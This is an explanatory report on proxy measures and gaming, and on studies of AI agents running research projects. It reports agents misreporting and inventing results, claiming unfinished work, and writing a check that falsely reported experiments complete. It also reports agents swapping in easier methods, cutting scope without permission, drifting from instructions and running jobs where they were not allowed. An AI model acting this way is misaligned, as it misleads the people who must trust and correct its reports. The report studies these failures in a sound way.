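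A school can reduce suspensions by ignoring bad behaviour. Suspensions are a useful sign partly because teachers don't usually decide how to handle behaviour with the number of suspensions in mind. That could change if the school makes fewer suspensions a target for its software, alongside higher scores.

### Gaming the measure

The doctors in CAST wanted to keep their patients alive but were mistaken about how to do it. *Gaming the measure*, by contrast, means raising a proxy measure without improving the target outcome, because the measure is rewarded. A teacher who is judged on her pupils' marks games the measure if she alters the marks or drills the class on a leaked exam.

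Goodhart returned to the problem almost fifty years after the Sydney conference. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, modelled a computer that learns to make predictions from honest data, after which people adjust their own data to get better predictions. Suppose a school's software predicts whether a pupil is ready for algebra, and her homework mark has a weight of β in the prediction. Inflating the mark by an amount a costs her ca²/2 in effort, where c reflects how hard it is to cheat. Her gain is βa, so she inflates the mark until one more point would cost as much as it brings, which happens at a = β/c. The prediction is then too high by

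β²/c

If the school doubles the weight on homework, pupils inflate their marks twice as much and the prediction error quadruples. If a chatbot makes cheating ten times easier, the error grows tenfold even if the school leaves the weight unchanged.

When cheating is equally hard for all pupils, all predictions are too high by the same amount, and the school can subtract it. Pupils then gain nothing by inflating their marks, although each still has a reason to do it. But the school can make this correction only if it knows how hard cheating is and knows that it is equally hard for everyone, which it won't be if some pupils have a chatbot at home and others don't.

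An AI agent in charge of a project has more ways to game a measure than a pupil does, because it may choose the test conditions, the readings to exclude and the results to report. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone. If the agent running the battery laboratory always keeps the analysis that gives the highest capacity, it will keep some good analyses and some that happen to discard cells that failed early. Repeating the analysis would give the same inflated figure. To find the error, somebody would have to look at the raw data or test the cells in a way the agent had no part in choosing.

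### How delay limits correction

If a project lasts T years and the real effect of a decision takes D years to show, there is time for about T/D rounds of making a change, seeing its real effect and adjusting. In twelve school years of ten months each, a pupil can take about 120 monthly tests, but there is time for only six rounds of correction if a change in teaching takes two years to show its true effect. The sixth result arrives as the pupil leaves school, so it can help only other children.

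A five-year research project can produce 60 monthly reports. But if the results of a decision take the same two years to appear, the project has time for only two full rounds of making a decision and seeing its results. If the laboratory changes course at the end of year four, nobody can judge the change until a year after the project has ended.

| Delay before the real effect shows | Rounds in twelve school years | Rounds in a five-year project |
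|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 | 10 |
| 1 year | 12 | 5 |
| 2 years | 6 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 1 |

If the effect of a change takes two years to show reliably, the software can adjust a child's lessons after each of 20 monthly tests before anyone knows whether the changes are helping. Suppose each adjustment raises her test scores by 0.05 standard deviations and lowers her real understanding by 0.02. After two years, her scores are up by one standard deviation and her understanding is down by 0.4. When the school discovers this, it has to work out which of the 20 changes did the damage. Testing the changes on randomly chosen groups of pupils would help, but each result would still take two years, and a faster AI would only make more changes in that time.

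Waiting for the real result also has a downside. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed companies to sell some drugs for serious diseases based on proxy measures such as laboratory results or scans, provided they run confirmatory trials afterwards. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, examined 90 uses of cancer drugs approved this way between 2012 and 2020. Of about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, 45 per cent received a drug for a use that trials have shown to prolong life. Another 17 per cent received one for a use that was later taken off the market.

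Early access still gave these patients an estimated 76,000 additional years of life, with two-thirds of the gain coming from just three of the approvals. So acting on a proxy can be right when delay is harmful, provided someone also runs the slower test. Slow confirmation can be a warning too. Among 102 early approvals that the agency later made permanent, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their confirmatory trials soonest.

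### When a proxy is safe to use

A proxy is reasonably safe when researchers have tested its link to the target outcome under the same kind of direction. Lowering blood pressure, for example, brings a patient no immediate benefit, but Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, notes that trials had amply shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes. Trials of new drugs of this type therefore only had to show that the drugs lowered blood pressure.

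Even if people who do well on a proxy also do well later, a treatment that improves the proxy may not improve the later outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with breast cancer. In some patients who receive drugs before surgery, the cancer disappears completely, and at any given time those patients run less than half the risk of a relapse or other serious setback that the others run. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the treatments' effects on how often tumours disappeared explained only 3 per cent of the variation in their effects on relapses and other serious setbacks.

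The other proxy, used in HER2-positive breast cancer, is the time a patient survives without the disease returning. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, treatments' effects on this measure explained 85 per cent of the variation in their effects on overall survival. Researchers who use this proxy can get an answer in about six years instead of thirteen.

Long-term records of ordinary schools can establish only a correlation between early scores and later success. They may show that children with high scores at 12 tend to do well at 25, but some of those children would have done well anyway because of their families or their health. Before a school lets software aim for higher scores, it needs trials of several ways of directing lessons, showing that the methods that raise scores most also do the most for pupils years later.

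Even a well-tested link between an early result and a later outcome can weaken. In one set of trials in advanced bowel cancer, a treatment's effect on how long the disease stayed under control explained 98 per cent of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later and larger set, it explained 46 per cent. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments for patients whose disease had progressed may have weakened the link. They also warn that a drug that works in a new way may not follow the pattern of older drugs. Similarly, if a new version of a school's software raises scores by a different method, the evidence from the old version may no longer hold.

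## What happened when AIs ran research projects for days or weeks?

When AI agents ran research projects for days or weeks, they did the engineering with little help but were poor at deciding what to try next. They dropped ambitious ideas after weak tests, stayed close to whatever had worked first, and sometimes replaced the assigned question with an easier one. The most detailed evidence comes from three small studies of machine-learning research, where an agent can run every experiment on a computer. Agents have done better on problems whose answers a computer can check, but the three studies are a closer test of how well agents decide what to try next.

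### Six days on two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two papers that were not yet public. An author of each paper then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the grader has already spent months on the question.

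Both original papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about building a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could search the web, run experiments on graphics processors (GPUs) and start helper agents. It had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and a separate budget for GPUs.

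The graders rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, thought the agent had hand-picked the traits, and he could not see why it had chosen such small data sets. Viet Nguyen, who graded the detector paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the prediction model and then concluded that no such signal could work.

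The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines by themselves. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five cases. Each paper contained a minor finding of some interest, and both graders found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The agents began to struggle when those hypotheses failed.

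Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the agents' logs. One was poor judgment about how much evidence a good paper needs. The agent on the personality project set aside 42 hours to explore several methods, but it stopped after 5 hours, having got some basic positive results from the first method and ignored the others. The instructions required 48 hours of exploration before writing, but a helper agent could waive the rule.

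The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination. They could send drafts to a helper that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. In fifteen rounds of revision, the helper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims until the paper was honest but had little substance, though the obvious response to hand-picked data was to collect better data. Nguyen praised the detector paper's honesty about its limitations but gave it the lowest possible grade.

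The agents also backtracked poorly. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never started over. Instead, it decided that the detector it had set out to build could not exist, and wrote a paper about that.

Both agents managed their resources badly. The personality agent used just over a third of its model credit and the detector agent about 40 per cent, although they could check their remaining time and money at any moment. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

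The last failure was *drift*, in which an agent gradually departs from its original aim or instructions without deciding to. The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time early in the run but later ignored them. Both final papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that instructions had less effect as the agents repeatedly condensed their history to fit into the model's limited working memory.

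Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was then given the same detector project in OpenAI's Codex software. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, so it had little left to test the best one properly. It found a real data set that had changed over time or place, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes, but it made no new contribution either. The two models mismanaged their money in opposite ways and produced similar papers, which suggests that the failures aren't specific to one model or one piece of software.

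Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Still, blind grading probably would not have reversed the result, because the agents' own reviewer also kept rejecting the papers. A fault in the agents' software is a more serious concern. It forced 14 resets in the detector run and 5 in the personality run, and each reset erased some of the agent's working memory. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, some experts think stricter controls around the model would fix part of the problem.

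### What twelve colleagues had predicted

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators in AI research, evaluation and policy to predict the results. They knew how the agents would work but not which questions the agents would get.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will the author rate the paper a weak accept or better? | Median chance of 30% | No, for both papers |
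| Will the agent take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Will it get stuck on errors it can't fix? | 9 of 11 said yes | Only once, on a software bug that people repaired |
| Will it report results selectively? | 7 of 11 said yes | No significant case found |
| Will it criticise its own work productively? | Half said yes | It found the faults but did not fix them |

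The forecasters underestimated the agents' engineering and honesty. Half of them overestimated the agents' self-criticism, perhaps because they expected an agent that could find a serious fault to act on it.

Their forecast for the grades is harder to score because there were only two papers. The median forecaster gave each paper a 30 per cent chance of a weak accept. If that was right and the two results were independent, both papers would be rejected 49 per cent of the time, so the two rejections are little evidence against the forecast. One forecaster gave a 95 per cent chance, which would make two rejections a 1-in-400 event. Seven of the twelve forecasters also said in advance that if the agents failed, it would be for lack of creativity and judgment, which is close to what the graders found.

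### Ten weeks on one design problem

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a much longer run, in which a single agent worked for about ten weeks, long enough for a hundred experiments. The agent submitted about 150 computing jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours.

The agent had to improve a network that recognises images. Vision transformers, the usual networks of this type, compare different parts of a picture. This one could only compare channels, the features a network picks out, such as edges or textures, so the agent couldn't simply copy a standard recipe.

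Each experiment followed the same loop:

1. Read the log of earlier experiments and, from the second phase on, search the literature if useful.
2. Propose one change and write down the reason for it.
3. Edit the settings or the code, and check that the network stays within its size and computing limits.
4. Add the plan to the log, submit one training job and stop until it finishes.
5. Record the network's accuracy and compare it with the best design so far.
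6. Keep the change if it beats that design. Otherwise, undo it.

The agent began with CIFAR-10, a standard test that involves sorting small pictures into ten categories. Its first change added a common component that the starting network lacked, and accuracy rose from 69.7 to 91.1 per cent. That change produced about four-fifths of the agent's total gain on this test, though the size of the improvement was due as much to the weak starting network as to the agent's skill.

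| Stage on CIFAR-10 | Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early gains | 6 | 4 | 5.71 |
| Tuning | 7 | 5 | 0.32 |
| Plateau | 29 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Recovery | 21 | 8 | 0.19 |

During the plateau, the agent kept adjusting settings for 29 experiments, although few adjustments helped. It never concluded that it had exhausted this kind of change. The recovery began when people gave it access to the literature, explicitly allowed it to change the code and told it to look for new mechanisms. Code changes then rose from 2 of 42 experiments to 16 of 21, and the share of changes it kept rose from 21 to 38 per cent. Accuracy rose modestly, from 95.1 to 96.6 per cent. Because people changed several things at once, nobody can tell which mattered most.

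The next test, CIFAR-100, had a hundred categories and used a larger network, and some of the agent's earlier choices now lowered accuracy. Turning off a technique that blends training pictures had raised accuracy by 0.68 points on the first test, but turning it back on raised accuracy by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100. The agent rechecked such choices only after a person told it to, which is a small-scale example of path dependence.

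In the last phase, on the much larger ImageNet test, the agent kept only 2 of 18 changes and raised accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 per cent. After the second success, it tried five variations on the same idea, and all five failed. In its notes, it repeatedly recommended moving to a fundamentally different design, but it usually tried another variation next. When it finally tried something different, that failed too.

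Safdar and Saadeldin list nine interventions by people:

| When | What people did |
|---|---|
| Start | Set the question, constraints, budget and working rules |
| First phase | Told the agent to stop after submitting a job instead of checking the queue itself |
| After 42 experiments | Gave it literature access, required it to cite prior work or declare an idea its own, and allowed code changes |
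| Move to CIFAR-100 | Allowed a larger network, chose the harder test and told the agent to retune its training settings |
| During that phase | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural changes |
| During that phase | Made it read the full log at the start of each session and introduced a summary document |
| Before the last phase | Demanded bold ideas and a novelty check on each, and suggested five directions |
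| Start of the last phase | Switched the test to ImageNet |
| End | Stopped the project after 18 more experiments |

People also supervised the run for one to two hours a day while it was active. They made some technical fixes, such as adding a script to block training jobs on a shared login computer after the agent had twice tried to run them there.

The agent chose its own steps, since none of these interventions picked an individual experiment. But people noticed the plateaus, decided when to move on and supplied new directions. The agent's last experiments included versions of all five suggestions. People therefore still provided much of what this report calls direction, even though Safdar and Saadeldin describe the run as autonomous.

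### Why a keep-or-discard rule makes search timid

Under the rule in step 6, a change survives only if it beats the best design so far in its first test. Programmers call this greedy hill-climbing. It can get stuck on a design that no small change improves, even if a very different design would be much better.

Suppose the current design scores 95 per cent after thirty rounds of tuning. A different design would reach 97 per cent with similar tuning, but designs like it average 92 per cent in their first test, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

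```
Current design:    95.0 → 95.2 → 95.3 → 95.5   (agent keeps each change)
Different design:  92.0 → 94.0 → 96.0 → 97.0   (agent stops after 92.0)
```

The different design has about a 1-in-740 chance of beating 95 per cent at the first attempt, so the agent will almost certainly discard it and never see the 97 per cent. Each small improvement to the current design lowers that chance further, to about 1 in 4,300 once tuning has raised the current design to 95.5 per cent. The rule also rejects two changes that help only in combination, because each fails when the agent tests it alone. In the battery laboratory, it would rule out almost any new family of materials whose first mixture did worse than the best existing one.

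A keep-or-discard rule tends to reject bold ideas, but it easily keeps changes that scored well by luck. The smallest gain the agent kept on CIFAR-10 was 0.01 percentage points, or one picture out of the 10,000 in the test. Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every successful experiment to check whether the gain held up. On a fresh set of 10,000 pictures, chance alone would typically shift an accuracy near 95 per cent by about 0.2 points. Comparing two networks on the same pictures is more precise, but some of the small gains in the log are still probably noise. If nobody retests a lucky design, real improvements then have to beat its inflated score.

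Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's timidity to this rule. Their best evidence is that the agent's behaviour changed sharply when people changed its tools and instructions, even though the model stayed the same. They also found habits that the rule can't explain. After a bold idea failed, the agent went back to small changes for several experiments, even when the instructions allowed another bold attempt. When it searched the literature, it kept returning to well-known papers.

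They suggest using one in every few experiments to test an untried mechanism, developing several designs in parallel, and letting the agent return to earlier designs. These remedies resemble the search for novelty that got Stanley and Lehman's simulated robots through the maze, but nobody has tested them on this problem. Because there was only one run and no human researcher for comparison, the split between the rule's effect and the model's is a well-argued guess.

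### Four attempts to write a paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) is the earliest of the three studies and used the weakest models. It describes four attempts to get from an idea to a finished paper, three of which failed. Six agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas, planned experiments and judged the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.

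In one, the agent was supposed to build a planner that searches through possible moves in an uncertain environment. Training completed less than 1 per cent of the required steps in an hour. Claude Code replaced the search with a simpler standard method and reported that it had preserved the project's "core" idea. Trehan and Chopra call this *implementation drift*. The experiment would have revealed little anyway, because the test game was so easy that both the new method and its rival almost never failed. They count that as a lack of *scientific taste*, the sense of which experiments are worth running.

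Another attempt required a working copy of a published system for comparison. The agent mistakenly gave its copy rewards that were always zero, so part of the system had nothing to learn from. The copy performed 95 per cent below the published benchmark, which made any comparison meaningless, but the agent went ahead anyway. Trehan and Chopra blame *insufficient domain intelligence*, since an experienced researcher would have recognised that the copy was broken.

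The remaining failure involved software for the card game Hanabi. The agent kept returning to an outdated library that was common in its training data, despite instructions to use an alternative. This *bias towards training data* also affected the other attempts.

The agents also had *memory problems*. They forgot settings they had chosen earlier, and one draft read like a list of experiments because the agent had not gone back to the original idea. Finally, they were prone to *overexcitement*, announcing success after obvious failures and describing ordinary work as the first of its kind.

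The fourth attempt succeeded after its research question changed. The agents first tried to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model do something it should refuse. They expected a model's answers to a jailbreak to vary in meaning each time it was given the prompt. The method missed 85 to 98 per cent of jailbreaks, so an agent changed the project's aim to explaining why. The main reason was that well-trained models refuse in almost the same words every time, so the detector classified the prompts as safe. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper and 47 others from 254 submissions.

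People had chosen this idea because it looked easy to carry out. They also caught faulty outputs that the agents had missed, and they toned down the claims. In the failed attempts, people usually ended the experiments before the revision agent could act, so the study provides little evidence about whether the agents could have recovered on their own.

### Which failures come from the workflow, and which from the model?

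| Failure | Kirgis and colleagues | Safdar and Saadeldin | Trehan and Chopra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticking to early or familiar choices | Explored for 5 of 42 planned hours | Always built on the current best design | Returned to outdated software |
| Settling for something easier | Argued that the detector was impossible | Preferred small changes to bold ones | Replaced the planner with a standard method |
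| Losing track of instructions or earlier work | Ignored rules on length and exploration | Needed a summary when the log grew too long | Forgot settings and the original idea |
| Overstating results | Rarely; added caveats instead | Rarely; kept honest records | Often |

The workflow, meaning the rules and software around the model, contributed a lot to some of these failures. The keep-or-discard rule is the clearest example. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to submit a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed one of them towards a grand negative claim. The Hanabi agent had to fit a complex program into a single file and responded with a simplified skeleton.

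The preference for familiar choices probably comes from the models, since it appeared under very different workflows and sometimes against explicit instructions. Committing too early also looks more like a model problem, because the agents in the shadow evaluations were free to start again and a second model with different software behaved similarly. Overstatement was common only with the oldest models, so it may depend on the model's training, though the instructions also differed.

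Changing the question can be good research or a way of avoiding a hard problem. When their methods failed, the jailbreak agents and the detector agent both wrote papers about the failure instead. The jailbreak paper documented a specific failure and explained its cause, while the detector paper drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts. A supervisor told only that an agent had "changed direction after negative results" could not distinguish these cases.

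Researchers would have to run several models under several workflows on the same question to separate the two causes properly. None of the three studies did that. Together they cover ten runs, including two pilots and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, all on machine learning.

### What changed with newer models

The largest follow-up, *Into the Unknown*, includes several models released since. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished ideas that would extend their own papers, and for the conditions a good extension would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 ideas, with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed a check on honesty and accuracy. In 90 papers the description did not match the code, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed.

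Newer models did much better on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in the shadow evaluations, met 65 per cent of the integrity conditions and 60 per cent of those specific to the research idea. Opus 5.5 met 90 and 80 per cent respectively. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 98 and 84 per cent, and 11 of its 15 papers passed the whole integrity check.

The standard was strict, because a single missed condition failed a paper. If meeting 90 per cent of the scientists' success conditions had been enough, GPT-6 Astra would have passed that part of the test on 4 of the 15 papers. GPT-6 Astra also graded all the work, including its own.

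Opus 4.8 failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on all 15 papers, although Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant cheating by the same model. These results are compatible because Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deliberate deception and had told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, while Lee and colleagues also counted careless mismatches between a paper and its records.

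Agents still fail in the older ways. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58, had failed to backtrack properly in 34 and had cut the scope of the task without permission in 21. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them off the list it used to launch them. It then used the same incomplete list to write a program that checked whether everything had run. The program missed the omission and reported that all 41 experiments were complete, and later reviews relied on that report.

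Each agent's results were also no better, on average, on the papers it spent longer on. But even the slowest agent typically finished within a day, so this finding may not apply to projects that last for months.

In all of these experiments except Trehan and Chopra's, people supplied the research question. Fujimura (*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, 2026) set only a broad area and let an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol choose the question. All five runs produced a finished paper, which AI reviewers rated at or near conference workshop standard.

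The agent's choice of research question depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. In earlier trial runs limited to computer science, it proposed mostly technical topics. When Fujimura removed that limit and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of its next 15 ideas were about such problems. In another trial, 7 of 15 ideas concerned compression, storage and similar topics, apparently because the instructions had limited the agent's own storage and computing time. Fujimura also changed other instructions between trials, so these were not controlled tests. But they suggest that a laboratory could steer years of research with one sentence in the instructions without realizing it.

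*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a still larger experiment, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies, reviewing each other's work and sharing their data. People chose the topics and budgets. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected claims they had made before publishing the study, often within hours. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) likewise describes the research as rigorous but less novel than human work, and still in need of human guidance.

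## Where has AI-led research succeeded, and why there?

AI-led research has succeeded mainly where people can check answers quickly and cheaply, and where a person chose the problem. The strongest results are in mathematics and machine learning. In biology, AI systems have found promising candidates within days, but laboratories then need weeks or longer to learn what those candidates do. Few projects have let an AI choose its own question, and those projects have produced weaker results.

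### Thousands of attempts at mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that people supplied about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

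OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

Some of the results come with a formal proof, written in a programming language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. A reader still has to confirm that the code states the intended problem, but does not have to follow the argument. Chen reports that OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof may contain errors. A mathematician has to read those results, which can be slow. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

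AI can also make results easier to check. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten problems, which the model found using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

A cheap check makes a low success rate affordable. If an attempt costs a, a check costs c and each attempt has a probability p of being right, the average cost of a confirmed result is

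(a + c) / p

Suppose each attempt costs $200 and has a one-in-ten chance of success. If checking an attempt costs $1, a confirmed result costs $2,010 on average. If the check is a $10,000 experiment, a confirmed result costs $102,000. An agent with poor judgment can still do well by trying everything when checks cost $1, but when they cost $10,000 it has to pick out the ideas that deserve an experiment.

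The check also has to be reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are right, and a reviewer accepts all of those and one in ten of the wrong ones. Then 90 of the 190 accepted answers, nearly half, are wrong.

A program can confirm that a solution is valid, but somebody has to search the literature to learn whether it is new. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a system that looked for its own problem in mathematics, quantum information or theoretical computer science. It had to improve on a best known result that a program could check exactly. Its first fully autonomous run took 1 hour 42 minutes, cost $9.86 and found nothing new. The system would have announced that it had beaten a record of 215, but an audit found that it had rediscovered a public solution.

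### Beating published methods in machine learning

Machine learning also allows fairly quick checks, because researchers can run a new method and an old one on the same test. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, describe a Google system built around such comparisons. They gave it 107 problems from papers accepted at leading conferences, along with the papers' code, and asked it to beat each paper's method, which it did on 86. The average improvement was 25.2 per cent, but the median was 7.7 per cent, so some very large gains pulled the average up.

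ScientistTwo first lists the weaknesses of the published method and proposes ways to fix them. It tries the most novel ideas on a small part of the test and tunes the promising ones before deciding whether to drop them. Each later round combines improved versions of earlier ideas with untried ones. This approach is less likely to get stuck than the keep-or-discard rule in the ten-week experiment, which gave a new design only one chance. Finally, ScientistTwo removes parts of the best method to see which matter, writes a paper, and runs extra experiments to answer an AI reviewer's objections. A project takes about two and a half days and costs $3,765 on average.

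ScholarPeer, the AI reviewer that had guided ScientistTwo's revisions, would have accepted 92 per cent of the 86 papers. A second AI reviewer, from Stanford, had no part in the revisions and would have accepted 72 per cent. On a subset of 49 papers, another round of revision raised ScholarPeer's acceptances from 39 to 46, while the Stanford reviewer's fell from 36 to 34. A drop of two papers could be chance, but there is no sign that the extra round helped with the Stanford reviewer. It clearly helped with ScholarPeer, the reviewer that ScientistTwo was trying to satisfy.

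Nine experienced human reviewers also read 33 of the papers and rated them as highly overall as accepted papers by people, though they slightly preferred the human papers' methods. ScientistTwo did less well against the best human work. The Stanford reviewer would have accepted 62 of 64 spotlight papers from one conference, but only 34 of the 49 papers that ScientistTwo wrote on problems taken from those spotlights. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not consistently produce major conceptual breakthroughs.

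### Why the same model failed on open questions

ScientistTwo used Claude Opus 4.8 for its coding. The agents whose six-day projects ended in two rejected papers ran on the same model, so the model alone cannot explain the difference in results.

ScientistTwo started with working code, a standard test and a score to beat, whereas the six-day agents had to decide what would count as a good answer and struggled once their first ideas failed. Anthropic's *Long running Claude* recommends multi-day autonomous work for well-defined scientific tasks with clear criteria for success, such as rewriting old software to match a reference version.

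The judges differed too. An author who had spent months on the question graded each six-day paper, while ScientistTwo's papers went mostly to AI reviewers, which can miss serious problems. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 10 of 37 manuscripts by autonomous systems passed automated review, and people then found fabricated or unsupported claims in some of those 10. Human reviewers also rated ScientistTwo's work favourably, which suggests that lenient AI reviewers are only part of the explanation, but these people had not spent months on the same problem.

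A higher score can show that a method works better on a test, but not that the problem was worth solving. ScientistTwo did not have to make that judgment, because people had already written and accepted a paper about each problem. A stricter trial would have the researchers who wrote the 107 original papers grade the new ones. In a similar test, Lee and colleagues asked scientists to set conditions for extensions of their own papers, and none of the 135 attempts met every condition.

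### Biology has to wait for the laboratory

*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company asked two Claude models to design small proteins that bind to target proteins. People chose the targets and wrote a long opening prompt, then gave no further scientific guidance. The models ran specialist design software and selected the best candidates in sessions of 24 or 48 hours.

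Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 protein designs and found 354 that bound to their targets, covering 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was between 23 and 35 per cent, depending on the model and set-up, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. All 90 designs for the remaining target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, failed. Anthropic notes that laboratory testing still takes weeks and that a protein that binds tightly is only a first step towards a drug.

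Physics results can also be slow to check. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, a physicist describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical calculation, which led to a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. Claude wrote more than 110 drafts, but it was careless enough that the physicist considered expert knowledge essential for judging the accuracy of its work.

At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI has more say in what to study. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a laboratory that combines language models, automated reasoning and Eve, a robot scientist and successor to King's robot Adam. The researchers gave the system earlier studies and information about yeast's genome and metabolism. It picked questions, recommended experiments and used the results to revise its hypotheses. People still chose to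 study yeast, and King, the study's senior author, says that scientists remain essential for setting research priorities.

### How much of a "Claude-led" discovery was Claude's?

In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes a 21-hour database search by about 950 agents. The agents collected more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them.

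One of those reports described a long series of evenly spaced repeats next to two genes. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Human scientists tested the repeats and found that they were active during a viral infection. Nobody knows what the system does, and nothing so far suggests that it edits genes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding a "Claude-led discovery". The company says people contributed only the opening prompt and the later laboratory work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. He had kept drafts in a private Claude account. He does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he can't demonstrate that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction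 than "autonomous" suggests.

Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. An opening prompt from such a team can contain years of judgment about where to look. Outsiders cannot yet compare Rodríguez Mestre's work with Anthropic's, so it remains unclear who made the finding first. The agents did examine far more candidates in a day than a person could. The dispute is about whether the finding was new and who directed the search, which are both harder to check than whether the pattern exists.

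| Result | Who chose the question? | How did people check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 372 mathematics results | People supplied about 4,000 problems | Formal proofs for some results, expert reading for the rest |
| ScientistTwo's 86 improved methods | People supplied each problem and the method to beat | Standard tests, AI reviewers and nine human reviewers |
| Claude's protein designs | People chose the targets | Weeks of laboratory tests |
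| Chalmers yeast research | People chose yeast, the AI chose questions about it | Laboratory experiments |
| Viral DNA pattern | People set the search, agents chose what to report | Laboratory tests, with the function still unknown |
| *Infinity Machine*'s first autonomous run | The AI chose the problem | A program and an audit, which found nothing new |

### How much a check costs

Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, make a similar distinction between fields. In mathematics and some kinds of programming, checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing and often gives an immediate answer, so a system can generate huge numbers of them and keep the good ones. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer. If a drug fails to shrink a tumour in mice, for example, the idea behind it may be wrong, or the dose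 may have been too low.

The figures below are rough orders of magnitude for the check alone, and costs vary widely within each field.

| Field | Typical check | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A computer checks a formal proof | Seconds to hours | Almost nothing to a few dollars |
| Machine learning | A researcher runs a method on a standard test | Hours to days | Tens to thousands of dollars |
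| Biology | A laboratory tests molecules or cells | Weeks to months | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars |
| Clinical research | Doctors run a randomised trial | Months to more than ten years | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars |

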